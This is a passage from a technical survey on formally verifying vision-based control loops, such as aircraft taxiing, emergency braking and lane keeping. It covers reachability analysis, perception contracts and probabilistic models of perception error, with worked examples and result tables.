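To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the software works backwards. It first labels every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline as a possible failure. Then it labels every cell that has at least one labelled successor, and it repeats this until no new labels appear. As a formula, with F = 1 for a labelled cell and F = 0 for any other,

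F(c) = max F(c′) over all successors c′ of c.

An unlabelled cell has only unlabelled successors, so an aircraft that starts in one stays on the runway however long it rolls. An aircraft that starts in a labelled cell may also stay on the runway, because the label may come from a successor that the over-approximation added.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The labelled cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near an edge and points outwards. Better perception would not help in many of these cells. Suppose the aircraft is 9.5 metres from the centreline and points 20 degrees outwards. With perfect estimates, the control law steers back at about 16 degrees, but the aircraft still moves a metre outwards in the next second and crosses the edge.

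For the second property, the software works forwards from all positions on the runway with heading errors of up to 10 degrees. The reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centreline and stops changing after 16 seconds. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method, the set took 22 seconds to stop changing.

### Keeping the link between state and command

The method treats the heading and the steering command as independent, although the command depends on the heading. With perfect estimates, small angles and a step of one second, the next heading is roughly

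θ′ = θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ = 0.56θ − 0.74p.

The right-hand expression varies by about 0.39 degrees over one grid cell. If the software computes a range for the command and then adds it to the range for θ, the result is about 0.80 degrees wide, roughly twice that.

Cai and colleagues therefore include the vehicle's motion in the function they analyse. Adding the equations of motion to the network as a last layer failed for taxiing, because the verifier's first, rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They instead used a slower method that computes the network's outputs exactly and records how each output depends on the inputs. It then replaces the equations of motion with linear ones and adds a margin for the approximation error. In one example, this reduced a cell's successors from 18 to 13.

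Their other remedy, called unrolling, avoids rounding the result to whole cells after every step. If F is one step of the loop, the software analyses

s₂ = F(F(s₀, z₀), z₁)

as one large network with the starting state and both sets of latents as inputs, and rounds only once. It also computes the set after the first step, since the aircraft must not be off the runway then either.

| Method | Cells reached from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final reachable set | Computing time |
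|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 | not given |
| Motion included, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Motion included, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The improvement matters when the proof has little margin. With grid cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the unrolled method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But 3,955 hours is more than five months on one machine, and unrolling three steps was not feasible.

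### Slower controllers are easier to verify

Rounding is a bigger problem in the emergency-braking example, where the car receives a new command 20 times a second. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. The slowest cars in the cell farthest from the obstacle roll less than 2 centimetres before they stop. But after one step the reachable set extends slightly past the edge of the cell, so the software adds the whole neighbouring cell. This repeats at later steps until the set reaches the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe.

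The equations of motion are linear here, so the researchers could add them as a layer and unroll the loop for up to three steps. They also tried controllers that update less often, which need fewer steps to cover the same time.

| Commands per second | Falsified | Verified, one step | Verified, two steps | Verified, three steps | Unresolved after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
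| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(The appendix of the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second. The table follows the main text.)

The slowest controller has more than twice as many verified cells as the fastest, but it also has 154 more falsified cells. An engineer who chose the controller with the most verified cells would therefore choose the one that crashes from more starting states.

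ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues try to remove this conflict by analysing a controller that acts continuously. In each cell, they replace the joined network with a linear formula for the command plus an error range. Standard tools for differential equations can then follow the aircraft through a whole time step, however often the controller acts. The formula must hold for every state the aircraft enters during the step, but these states are not known in advance. The researchers therefore simulate random paths, fit the formula over a somewhat larger region than these paths cover, and enlarge the region if the computed states leave it.

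In the taxiing example, the fixed-frequency analysis verified 90 per cent of the cells at one command per second, 76 per cent at ten and none at 100. The continuous version verified 84 per cent.

This result is a proof only if the network's command always stays within the error range of the linear formula. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues checked this with two verifiers, but both were inconclusive for about 80 per cent of the cells, even with a 12-hour limit for one of them. Most of the other checks succeeded, but a few found commands about 5 per cent outside the range. Widening the ranges by 10 per cent reduced the verified share only slightly, to 83 per cent, but that figure still relies on unconfirmed ranges for most cells.

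### Choosing where to split a cell

Smaller cells give tighter bounds, but splitting every cell in every dimension soon takes too much computation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of their work on world models without latents, distinguishes two reasons why a cell may remain unresolved. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no proof can succeed until the software separates them. In a loose cell, all states have the same outcome, but the bounds are too wide to prove it.

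They use 1,000 simulated runs to estimate where the border between safe and unsafe states lies, and split mixed cells across it. For a loose cell, they try cutting it in half along each dimension d and simulate one run from the centre of each half. Then they add up the differences between the two runs' commands,

S_d = Σ |u_t⁽¹⁾ − u_t⁽²⁾| over all steps t,

and cut along the dimension with the largest sum. The simulations only decide where to cut, so a poor estimate costs time but cannot make an unsafe cell count as safe.

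The method helps most when part of the state is not visible in the image. In the pole-balancing task, a single image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not how fast either is changing. The cart's speed affects the commands only through later images. After 800 seconds of computing, cutting along all four dimensions left 22 per cent of the starting set unresolved, compared with 8 per cent for the new rule. On a braking task with four variables, 56 per cent remained unresolved, even though the test covered only distances of 6 to 8 metres, speeds of 6 to 6.4 metres per second and two seconds of driving.

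Geng and colleagues also measured what makes their reachable sets wider than necessary. They computed a second set using the range of commands found by dense sampling, so that only the equations of motion added extra states. By this estimate, the generator and the controller network together cause 67 to 78 per cent of the extra width on average, depending on the task. Their share rises from 36–62 per cent for small starting sets to 83–96 per cent for large ones. Perception is therefore the weakest part of these proofs computationally too, even when a generator describes the images exactly.

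### Emergency braking: from 3,868 unresolved cells to none

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published a complete analysis of the grey-image version of the braking example, using Cai and colleagues' generator and controller at the full 20 commands per second. They simulated 5,000 random starts in each cell to find the falsified cells. For the other cells, they then computed reachable sets, tightened the bounds and, where necessary, divided cells into up to 36 pieces, or 144 for three cells.

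The next stage is unrolling. In the last stage, the software computes forwards to find the states the car could reach, for as long as the bounds remain useful. It then works backwards from a collision to find every state that could still lead to one in the remaining time. If the two sets don't overlap, the car cannot crash.

| Images and surrogate | Analysis | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
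|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work on one graphics processor, so 1,043 GPU-hours are about 43 days on one processor. About 1,030 of those hours went into the cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. Their figure of 374 hours is not strictly comparable, because it is for the controller with ten commands per second and they used a mixture of machines.

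Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the grey cells, and forward analysis with tighter bounds and splitting verified 2,759. Unrolling, which had made Cai and colleagues' proofs possible, settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

For colour images, the analysis has resolved 82 per cent of the cells. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 are unresolved because the analysis has not yet reached them. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or five months on one GPU. They describe these as the first results for the colour version, which is true only at 20 commands per second. Cai and colleagues had already verified 5,707 cells and falsified 3,517 at ten commands per second, using their own colour generator.

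### What a falsified cell means

More than a third of the grid is falsified, but this fraction is a poor measure of perception because a crash is unavoidable from many of the starting states. For example, a car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second will crash if it starts 20 metres away, whatever the controller does.

The simulated car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared even when the controller does not brake. From 15 metres per second, it needs about 15 metres to stop with full braking and about 45 metres with none. At that speed, the camera images can affect whether the car stops in time only when it has between about 15 and 45 metres to do so.

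The two limits divide the grid's 10,000 cells into three parts. The counts below are approximate because they use the braking model's rounded constants.

| Starting states in the cell | Cells | Verified (grey images) | Falsified (grey images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one crashes even with full braking | 3,320 | 0 | 3,320 |
| All stop in time without any braking | 3,780 | 3,780 | 0 |
| The braking command decides | 2,900 | 2,760 | 140 |

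About 96 per cent of the falsified cells therefore contain a start from which a crash is unavoidable. At most about 140 cells can have failed because of perception, the controller or the generator. If these cells lie along the border of the region where a crash is unavoidable, they form a strip only about a metre wide, where the car has to brake almost fully from the first image.

The same arithmetic lowers the value of the verified cells, because more than half of the 6,536 would be safe with the camera switched off. Cai and colleagues verified 2,669 cells, fewer than the 3,780 that anyone can prove safe without analysing the network. Akinwande and colleagues verified 3,774 by backward analysis, almost the same number as those 3,780, and they may be largely the same cells. Their strongest result is the other 2,760 or so of the 6,536, which make up 95 per cent of the cells where braking matters.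 For colour images, the corresponding number is at least 900 so far.

A deceleration of 2.53 metres per second squared is also high for a car that is not braking. In Geng and colleagues' braking task, the corresponding value is between 0.3 and 0.55. With a lower value, fewer cells would be safe by default, and the proof would depend more on perception.

Engineers can find the cause of an avoidable crash by repeating the simulated run. If the car still crashes when the controller receives the exact distance, the controller brakes too late or too weakly. If it crashes only with estimated distances, they can replace the generated images with ones the driving simulator draws for the same states. The crash is a perception failure, at least in the simulator, if it still happens with these images, and an artefact of the surrogate if it doesn't. This distinction is especially important for the grey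 images, in which the GAN reproduces the scene poorly.

### Light that changes twenty times a second

The latents, like the environment factors they stand for, may change freely from one step to the next. A falsified cell in the colour version may therefore depend on jumps in the sun's height that no real drive could produce. Before blaming the perception network, engineers should check whether the crash also happens when the sun's height is held constant.

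Letting the latents change freely also makes proofs harder. For example, a network might overestimate the distance when the sun is low and underestimate it when the sun is high. If the sun's height is fixed, the network makes only one kind of error. If the height can change at every step, the reachable set has to cover both kinds each time, so it grows in both directions.

One remedy would be to treat the sun's height as a third state variable that does not change, but dividing it into 100 intervals would turn 10,000 cells into a million. Unrolling can solve the problem over a few steps with less computation, because all the copies of the generator can share one latent, which also gives the verifier fewer inputs. However, the latent is no longer shared once the software rounds the result and starts the next group of steps.

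For taxiing, free latents are more realistic. They mainly represent the distance along the runway, which changes by 5 metres between commands, so a centreline dash can disappear from one image to the next. But the proof also covers an aircraft that never sees a dash, even though the dashes come at regular intervals.

### Attention layers and larger images

Cai and colleagues' colour controller uses an attention layer as its perception head, the part that estimates the distance. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional head because attention is hard to bound. To measure the difference in compute, they ran three perception heads for about ten GPU-hours each, starting with the same 100 cells.

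| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | Time per verified cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.17 m |

Attention roughly doubles the computation per verified cell when heads are similar in size and accuracy. Most of the remaining increase comes from the size of the original head, which is also more than twice as accurate. The colour proof therefore applies to a head that is easier to verify but makes larger errors.

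The generator can also be an obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues report that analysing the original colour generator, which also contains an attention layer, required more memory than their graphics processor had. Cai and colleagues analysed it at ten commands per second, but three unrolled steps took 3,609 hours, almost ten times as long as for the grey version.

All of these networks receive very small images. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, compared with 216,000 for Boeing's TaxiNet and 6.2 million for a full-HD colour frame. Geng and colleagues use 96×96 grey images, which have 9,216 numbers, but their controller has only two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Larger images need a larger generator and a larger perception network, and the verifier has to bound both together.

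Two state variables are enough for a car that drives straight at a stationary obstacle, but a car that steers or follows moving traffic would also need more variables. Cai and colleagues warn that computing time could increase exponentially with the number of variables. Four variables with 100 intervals each give 100 million cells, which would take more than three years even at one second per cell.

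## Perception contracts and the error a controller can tolerate

A perception contract makes a closed-loop proof much simpler by replacing the images and the perception network with a limit on how wrong the controller's estimate of the state can be. The contract is a map M that assigns a set M(s) of allowed estimates to every actual state s. For a car 30 centimetres to the right of the lane centre, M(s) might contain every offset from 10 to 50 centimetres.

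### Correctness and conformance

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of a contract. The first is correctness, which means that the loop is safe even if the controller receives the worst estimate in M(s) at every step:

s′ = f(s, C(y)) for any y in M(s).

The second is conformance, which means that the real network never leaves the contract:

P(h(s, ξ)) ∈ M(s) for every state s the vehicle can reach and every ξ in Ξ.

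If both conditions hold and f describes the vehicle correctly, every path of the real loop is also a path of the loop with M, so the real loop is safe.

Engineers can prove correctness with established methods, because the condition involves only the dynamics, the controller and M. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the network, and it remains valid if they retrain the network. Conformance also involves the sensor h, so nobody can prove it for a real camera. Engineers instead test it by collecting images with known ground truth, running the network on each and counting how many estimates lie in M(s).

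The definition looks circular because the states that the vehicle can reach depend on the estimates. Li and colleagues therefore test conformance on a larger region, which can be crude as long as it is certain to contain those states.

A contract resembles a specification of the network, but M refers to the actual state, which is not part of the network's input or output. Two different scenes can produce the same image, and the same estimate can then satisfy the contract in one scene and violate it in the other. A neural network verifier therefore cannot check whether a network conforms to the contract. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, compare the actual state to a ghost variable, which appears in a program's specification but cannot be read by the program.

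### How much error a lane-keeping car can tolerate

Let x be a car's offset from the lane centre in metres, and let x + e be the estimate, so that e is the perception error. At each step, the controller corrects a fifth of the estimated offset, and a disturbance w, such as wind, moves the car by up to 5 centimetres:

x′ = x − 0.2(x + e) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05.

The car must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre. The equation simplifies to x′ = 0.8x − 0.2e + w, so if the error and the disturbance both push outwards, the next offset is 0.8|x| + 0.2|e| + 0.05. This is at most 0.8 if

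|e| ≤ 3.75 − 4|x|.

The car can therefore tolerate an error of 3.75 metres at the centre but only 0.55 metres at the edge. A uniform contract, with one limit for all states, has to use the strictest value, 0.55 metres, everywhere. Both contracts are correct, because a car that starts within the limit is still within it after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

The choice of contract can determine whether a network conforms. Suppose a network is off by up to 1 metre when the car is within 0.6 metres of the centre, and by up to 0.4 metres further out. It violates the uniform contract but satisfies the state-dependent one, which allows errors of at least 1.35 metres in the inner region.

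The contract guarantees safety but not a comfortable ride. At the centre, an error of 3.75 metres moves the car 75 centimetres sideways in one step, and the disturbance can push it another 5 centimetres, to the 0.8-metre limit. The uniform contract covers the separate danger of a constant error. If every estimate is off by 0.55 metres in the same direction and the disturbance pushes the same way, the car gradually drifts to exactly 0.8 metres.

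Even the state-dependent contract is stricter than it has to be, because it ignores the sign of the error. When the car is at the right-hand edge, an estimate that is too far to the right merely makes it steer back harder. The exact condition is

4x − 3.75 ≤ e ≤ 4x + 3.75,

which at x = 0.8 allows any error from −0.55 to 6.95 metres. Any error outside this range could take the car over the limit in the next step.

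Păsăreanu and colleagues, whose 2023 analysis covers Boeing's TaxiNet, call such a condition the weakest assumption. According to Li and colleagues, Păsăreanu's group derives it from the safety requirement and the known parts of the system without examining the network, so it applies to any network that engineers might install. The group's models also attach probabilities to the estimates. Astorga and colleagues point out that for a realistic system, the full set of harmless estimates may be too complicated to write down in a simple logic. Practical contracts therefore usually describe a simpler subset.

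### Contracts for a lane-keeping network

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built contracts for a simulated electric car. Its perception network, LaneNet, takes colour images of 512×256 pixels. Each image consists of 393,216 numbers, about 3,000 times as many as the small taxiing network takes. The car drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide.

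They divided offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 cells. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's estimate from the ground truth, including any systematic error, and used the prediction as the centre of M(s). They then used an optimisation program to search for the estimate closest to this centre that would make the controller violate the safety requirement, and set the radius of M(s) just below that distance. The finest grid took about 18 minutes to compute. As a further check, they verified the contract together with the controller's C code.

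This method makes the contract correct by construction, but it does not show whether LaneNet's estimates satisfy it. Hsieh and colleagues tested each cell with at least 300 images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. In several cells of the finest grid, more than 90 per cent of the estimates lay within the contract, but almost none did around the lane centre, where the car is safest.

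The cause was the safety requirement Hsieh and colleagues had chosen, that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increase. In the lane example without disturbance, the corresponding requirement is that |x| never increases, which gives the contract |e| ≤ |x|. The position estimate may then be wrong by at most 1 centimetre when the car is 1 centimetre off centre, and must be exact when the car is in the centre. For the same car and controller, the requirement to stay within 0.8 metres allows the largest errors at the centre.

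Requiring only that the combined measure stay below a fixed limit removed the gap around the centre. Conformance remained low only in two corners of the grid, where the car really is in danger. Low conformance can therefore result from an overly strict requirement as well as from a poor network. The same pattern appeared in a second system, a robot that drives between rows of maize and tobacco.

With 300 images, the actual conformance in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured value, with 90 per cent confidence. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so the bound could be wrong in up to 16 of 160 cells on average. The car receives ten commands per second, so at 90 per cent conformance, one estimate per second lies outside the contract on average. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading conformance as the probability that the whole system is safe.

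Astorga and colleagues search for contracts in the form of logical formulas. They start with images for which they know the ground truth and have checked that the network's estimates are harmless. A learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that accepts all these pairs of states and estimates. A verifier then looks for another pair that the tree also accepts but that would break the safety argument. If it finds one, the algorithm has to propose a new tree that excludes it, and the search ends when the verifier finds no more. One resulting contract branches on whether

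y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163,

where y and θ are the actual offset and heading, and d and ψ are the estimates. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could easily write such formulas by hand.

They also suggest using contracts to monitor vehicles in places where extra sensors can supply the ground truth. This reveals more than checking whether the car stays in its lane. A wrong estimate may do no harm on a dry road but still violate the contract, because it would be dangerous at a higher speed or on a wet surface.

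### Landing an aircraft and flying a drone through gates

Li and colleagues reverse the order by first choosing the conformance they want, such as 90 per cent, and then fitting a contract just wide enough to contain that share of the sampled estimates. They then check whether the contract is correct. If the computed reachable set partly leaves the permitted region, their algorithm divides the starting states, keeps only the environmental conditions around a nominal one in which the system works, and fits a new contract to those conditions. The algorithm stops when it finds either a contract that passes the check or a set of starting states and conditions from which the reachable set leaves the permitted region completely.

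In Li and colleagues' first case, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and a height of 120 metres. Its perception software calculates the aircraft's pose from key points that a neural network marks on the runway. The aircraft and its surroundings are simulated, but the perception code is what engineers built for the landing system. They varied the strength of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 (the nominal value is 1) and the sun's angle to the runway from about −6 to 34 degrees.

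After twelve rounds, the algorithm had removed most of the very dim and very bright conditions, along with a region where the ambient light was close to nominal and the sun stood at 14 to 23 degrees. There, glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles but in much weaker ambient light, between 0.4 and 0.6, perception was reliable because the sun made up for the missing light. Tests that vary one factor at a time could easily miss such a combination.

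In the second case, a drone flies through a series of gates in a simulator that researchers built from photographs of their laboratory. Its perception software, a particle filter, makes many guesses about the drone's position and keeps those that fit the latest image.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, sun angle | ambient light, fog |
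| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the sampled images | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows suggest that the algorithm found a useful boundary between good and bad conditions. For a second set of starting positions, it returned a counterexample for the landing system, and all 30 simulated approaches from those positions failed.

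But the safety theorem applies only if every estimate lies within the contract, and in the simulated landings, 410 of the 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of about 14 in each of the 30 landings. One flight left the computed reachable set but stayed within the permitted region. The successful landings therefore show that the system tolerates some violations, although the proof does not cover any. For the drone, even the target allows three in ten estimates to violate the contract.

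The particle filter's estimate depends on earlier images as well as the current one, so the drone can reach the same state by two routes and get different estimates. M, however, depends only on the state. Li and colleagues therefore collected their samples along the planned route, and the conformance they measured may not apply to other routes.

### Error bounds in control theory

Control engineers start with a bound on the error and look for a controller that can tolerate it. Sarah Dean and co-authors developed this approach for cameras. According to Li and colleagues, Dean's team first designed controllers with robustness guarantees for linear systems and then extended the idea to control barrier functions.

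A barrier function, such as 0.8 − |x| in the lane example, is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The controller may use only commands that keep the function from becoming negative. A measurement-robust barrier function applies this rule to every state compatible with the estimate, since any of them could be the actual state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, note that such a function may not exist if the error bound is too large.

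In the lane example, suppose the controller can shift the car sideways by any distance, the estimate is 0 and the error bound is η. The car can then be anywhere from −η to η. After the shift, it has to be within 0.75 metres of the centre, because the disturbance can add another 0.05 metres. If η is greater than 0.75, no single shift can achieve this for both ends of the range, so no command is safe. The original control law tolerates a uniform error of only 0.55 metres, so a better controller could raise the tolerable error by 0.2 metres without any improvement in perception.

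Lin and colleagues analyse a given controller instead of designing a new one. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, treats the perception error as an opponent that can choose any error within the bound at every moment. Let l(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest unsafe state, with negative values inside the unsafe region. The method computes

V(s, t) = the smallest value of l that the opponent can force between time t and the end time T.

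If V is positive, no sequence of permitted errors can make the vehicle unsafe before T. Software computes V by solving a differential equation numerically on a grid, backwards in time from T.

They applied it to the taxiing example with almost the same control law as Katz and colleagues, trying wider and wider bounds on the network's errors on simulated runway images. With bounds that contained 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, they could prove that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead would stay safe for 20 seconds. At 99.7 per cent, the proof failed for this controller but succeeded for others with different gains. Each calculation took at most two seconds on one graphics processor, whereas analyses of the taxiing loop with generated images took many hours.

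The verification is fast because it leaves out the images, and its result depends entirely on the error bound. About one test image in 300 had a larger error than the proof allows. Like the uniform lane contract, the bound is also the same at every state, so it doesn't allow larger errors where the aircraft could tolerate them.

In a second case study, on a lunar rover, the error bound changes over time. The rover estimates its movement from camera images, and in the dark its possible position error grows by 10 centimetres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. For each state, Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive without light. They also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid point with random errors, but these missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

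In a simplified version of this task, the regions that RoVer-CoRe could not prove safe were smaller than those left by NNV, an established verification tool that follows sets of states step by step. NNV's were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. However, RoVer-CoRe also uses a grid, so it too is limited to systems with few state variables, such as the rover, which has three.

### A moving vehicle does not know its actual state

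Engineers can test a contract on labelled images, but a car on the road cannot look up M(s) because it doesn't know s. It can detect only some violations from the estimate alone. Under the uniform lane contract, a car within the 0.8-metre limit can never receive an estimate beyond 1.35 metres, so a larger value means that the car is outside the limit or the estimate violates the contract. But if the car is 0.7 metres from the centre and the estimate is 0, the error exceeds what the contract allows, and the car cannot tell this from the estimate.

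Researchers therefore reverse the contract and compute which states could have produced a given estimate y:

M⁻¹(y) = { s : y ∈ M(s) }.

This set is the preimage of y. Under the uniform contract, an estimate of 0.5 metres means the car is between −0.05 metres and the limit at 0.8 metres. Under the state-dependent contract, an estimate of 2 metres means the car is between −0.35 and 0.58 metres. Although this estimate is far outside the permitted region, the car cannot be near the region's edge, because the contract does not allow such a large error there.

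Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned the reverse direction from data. They trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements to take a quadcopter's state and its estimate of a landing pad's position, and output an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the pad and also large ones, since an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the pad but wouldn't help locate it.

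The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10×10×5 centimetres. Otherwise, it flies closer and measures again. A real quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials with this procedure, but failed nine times out of ten when it fully trusted the first estimate. The perception software was a conventional detector for a printed marker, not a learned network, and most of the error arose because the camera image lagged behind the position measurements.

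The researchers then increased the lag by changing one software setting, the size of the camera's buffer. The inverse contract failed, meaning that the ellipsoid missed the pad, in 0.19 per cent of measurements at the setting used for training, 0.93 per cent at the next setting and 11.05 per cent at the largest, which is almost 60 times the rate at the training setting. The paper gives about 300 measurements per test, but a single miss among 300 would be 0.33 per cent, so either that count or the 0.19 per cent must be wrong.

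An inverse contract learned this way also depends on how often the vehicle visited each state during data collection. If a car's training data came almost entirely from the middle of the lane, the network would learn that the car is probably near the middle, whatever the estimate. The exact preimage does not depend on how often states were visited, because M applies to each state separately. Calibrating a learned set on fresh data can give it a stated coverage, but only for conditions like those in the data.

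Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use preimages to correct a car's estimates while it drives. The software selects the most dangerous state in the preimage and gives it to the controller as if it were the actual state. If the car ahead could be 20 to 30 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 20 metres away. Miao et al. prove that this keeps the car safe if the network conforms to the contract and if any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

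The method was tested in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and stays in its lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six types of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe when the controllers received exact states, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with camera-based perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8 per cent.

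Miao and colleagues trained a neural network to produce a range of possible states, because they considered computing the preimage from a contract too complex. On test data, this range contained the actual state 91.2 per cent of the time, so the theorem's first condition did not hold. They attribute all 12 remaining failures to states outside the range.

The results also show how much safety depends on the controller. With the same perception software and correction, a simple geometric steering law was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios. Stanley, another standard law, was safe in 12, and pure pursuit in only six.

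The theorem's second condition is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking for a near car is also safe if the car is further away. It can fail for the position in the lane, where danger lies on both sides. Under the state-dependent lane contract, an estimate of 0.5 metres is compatible with every position from −0.65 to 0.8. The most dangerous of these is 0.8, so the corrected controller steers left as if the car were at the right-hand edge. If the car is actually at −0.65, this command and the disturbance take it to −0.86, outside the limit. With the uncorrected estimate, it would have moved only to −0.8. A safe correction would need a command that works for every state compatible with the estimate, as measurement-robust barrier functions provide. Here, shifting the estimate 7.5 centimetres to the left would be enough.

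## Perception as a table of error probabilities

A perception contract treats an error that occurs in one image in a thousand the same as one that occurs in every image. For Boeing's TaxiNet, a contract that allowed every error in the test data would let the aircraft fail after two steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore record how often each error occurs and use those frequencies to calculate how likely the loop is to fail, instead of trying to prove that it can't fail.

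### From counts to probabilities

They start from a confusion matrix, a table that developers routinely use to evaluate classifiers. Each row is an actual class, each column is an estimated class, and each cell contains a number of test images. TaxiNet outputs metres and degrees, so Păsăreanu and colleagues first sorted its estimates into five position classes (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and three heading classes. Together the classes cover positions up to 8 metres from the centreline and headings up to 35 degrees. This is the heading table for the 11,108 test images, with probabilities in brackets:

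| Actual heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

Each probability is the number of images in the cell divided by the total for its row:

α(s, ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / Σₖ C(s, k),

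where C(s, ŝ) is the number of images with actual class s and estimated class ŝ. When the aircraft points right, for example, the network estimates "left" with probability 211/1,972, or 0.107. Because each row has its own total, it doesn't matter that the data contain far more images of an aircraft pointing straight ahead than of one pointing right.

TaxiNet chose the correct position class for 62.4 per cent of the images and the correct heading class for 70.0 per cent. It confused the two sides of the centreline in only eight images. Its heading errors are more serious, because it mistook right for left in more than a tenth of the images in which the aircraft pointed right, but never mistook left for right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does better when the aircraft points left.

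### The loop as a Markov chain

The table replaces both the camera and the network. To complete the loop, Păsăreanu and colleagues add a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft that use the same classes. The controller can command left, right or straight on. If the estimated position is left of the centreline, it commands a right turn unless the estimated heading is already to the right, and it does the reverse on the other side. If the estimated position is in the centre, it corrects only the heading.

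A turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft one position class sideways and changes its heading by one class. If the aircraft already points right, another right turn takes its heading past 35 degrees, which counts as a failure. The aircraft also fails if it leaves the taxiway, which happens when it is more than 8 metres from the centreline.

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the aircraft got there. The probability V of failing within k + 1 steps from a state s is then

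Vₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) Vₖ(s′), summed over all next states s′,

with V = 1 for a failed state and V₀ = 0 for all others. A program called a probabilistic model checker, in this case PRISM, does this calculation. The size of the calculation depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network or its images.

### Two wrong turns in a row

The first two steps are short enough to work out by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, so the correct command is to go straight on. It turns right if the network gets the position right but estimates the heading as left. It also turns right if the network places it left of the centreline and estimates the heading as straight or left. The probability is

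0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.

The aircraft is now right of the centreline and points right. The same two combinations of estimates would make it turn right again, but in this state their probability is

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037.

Multiplying the unrounded values gives 0.0098, so about one run in a hundred exceeds the heading limit after two steps. We calculated this figure from the published tables because Păsăreanu and colleagues show their failure probabilities only as curves. The probability of two wrong left turns in a row is about 5 in a million.

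Continuing the calculation for 30 steps gives a failure of either kind in about 48 per cent of runs. This is not a forecast for Boeing's aircraft, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong command moves the aircraft by a whole position class (3.2 metres wide on average) and turns it by a whole heading class. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer classes and to check the model in hardware simulations.

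### Rejecting suspicious images

The study also tests a run-time check that rejects images TaxiNet is likely to misread. A learning algorithm searched the values inside the network's last layers for 5,554 other test images to find patterns that occurred only when the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern consists of eight conditions on individual units, and all 755 images that met them had errors of this size. If a new image matches one of the selected patterns, the system rejects it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

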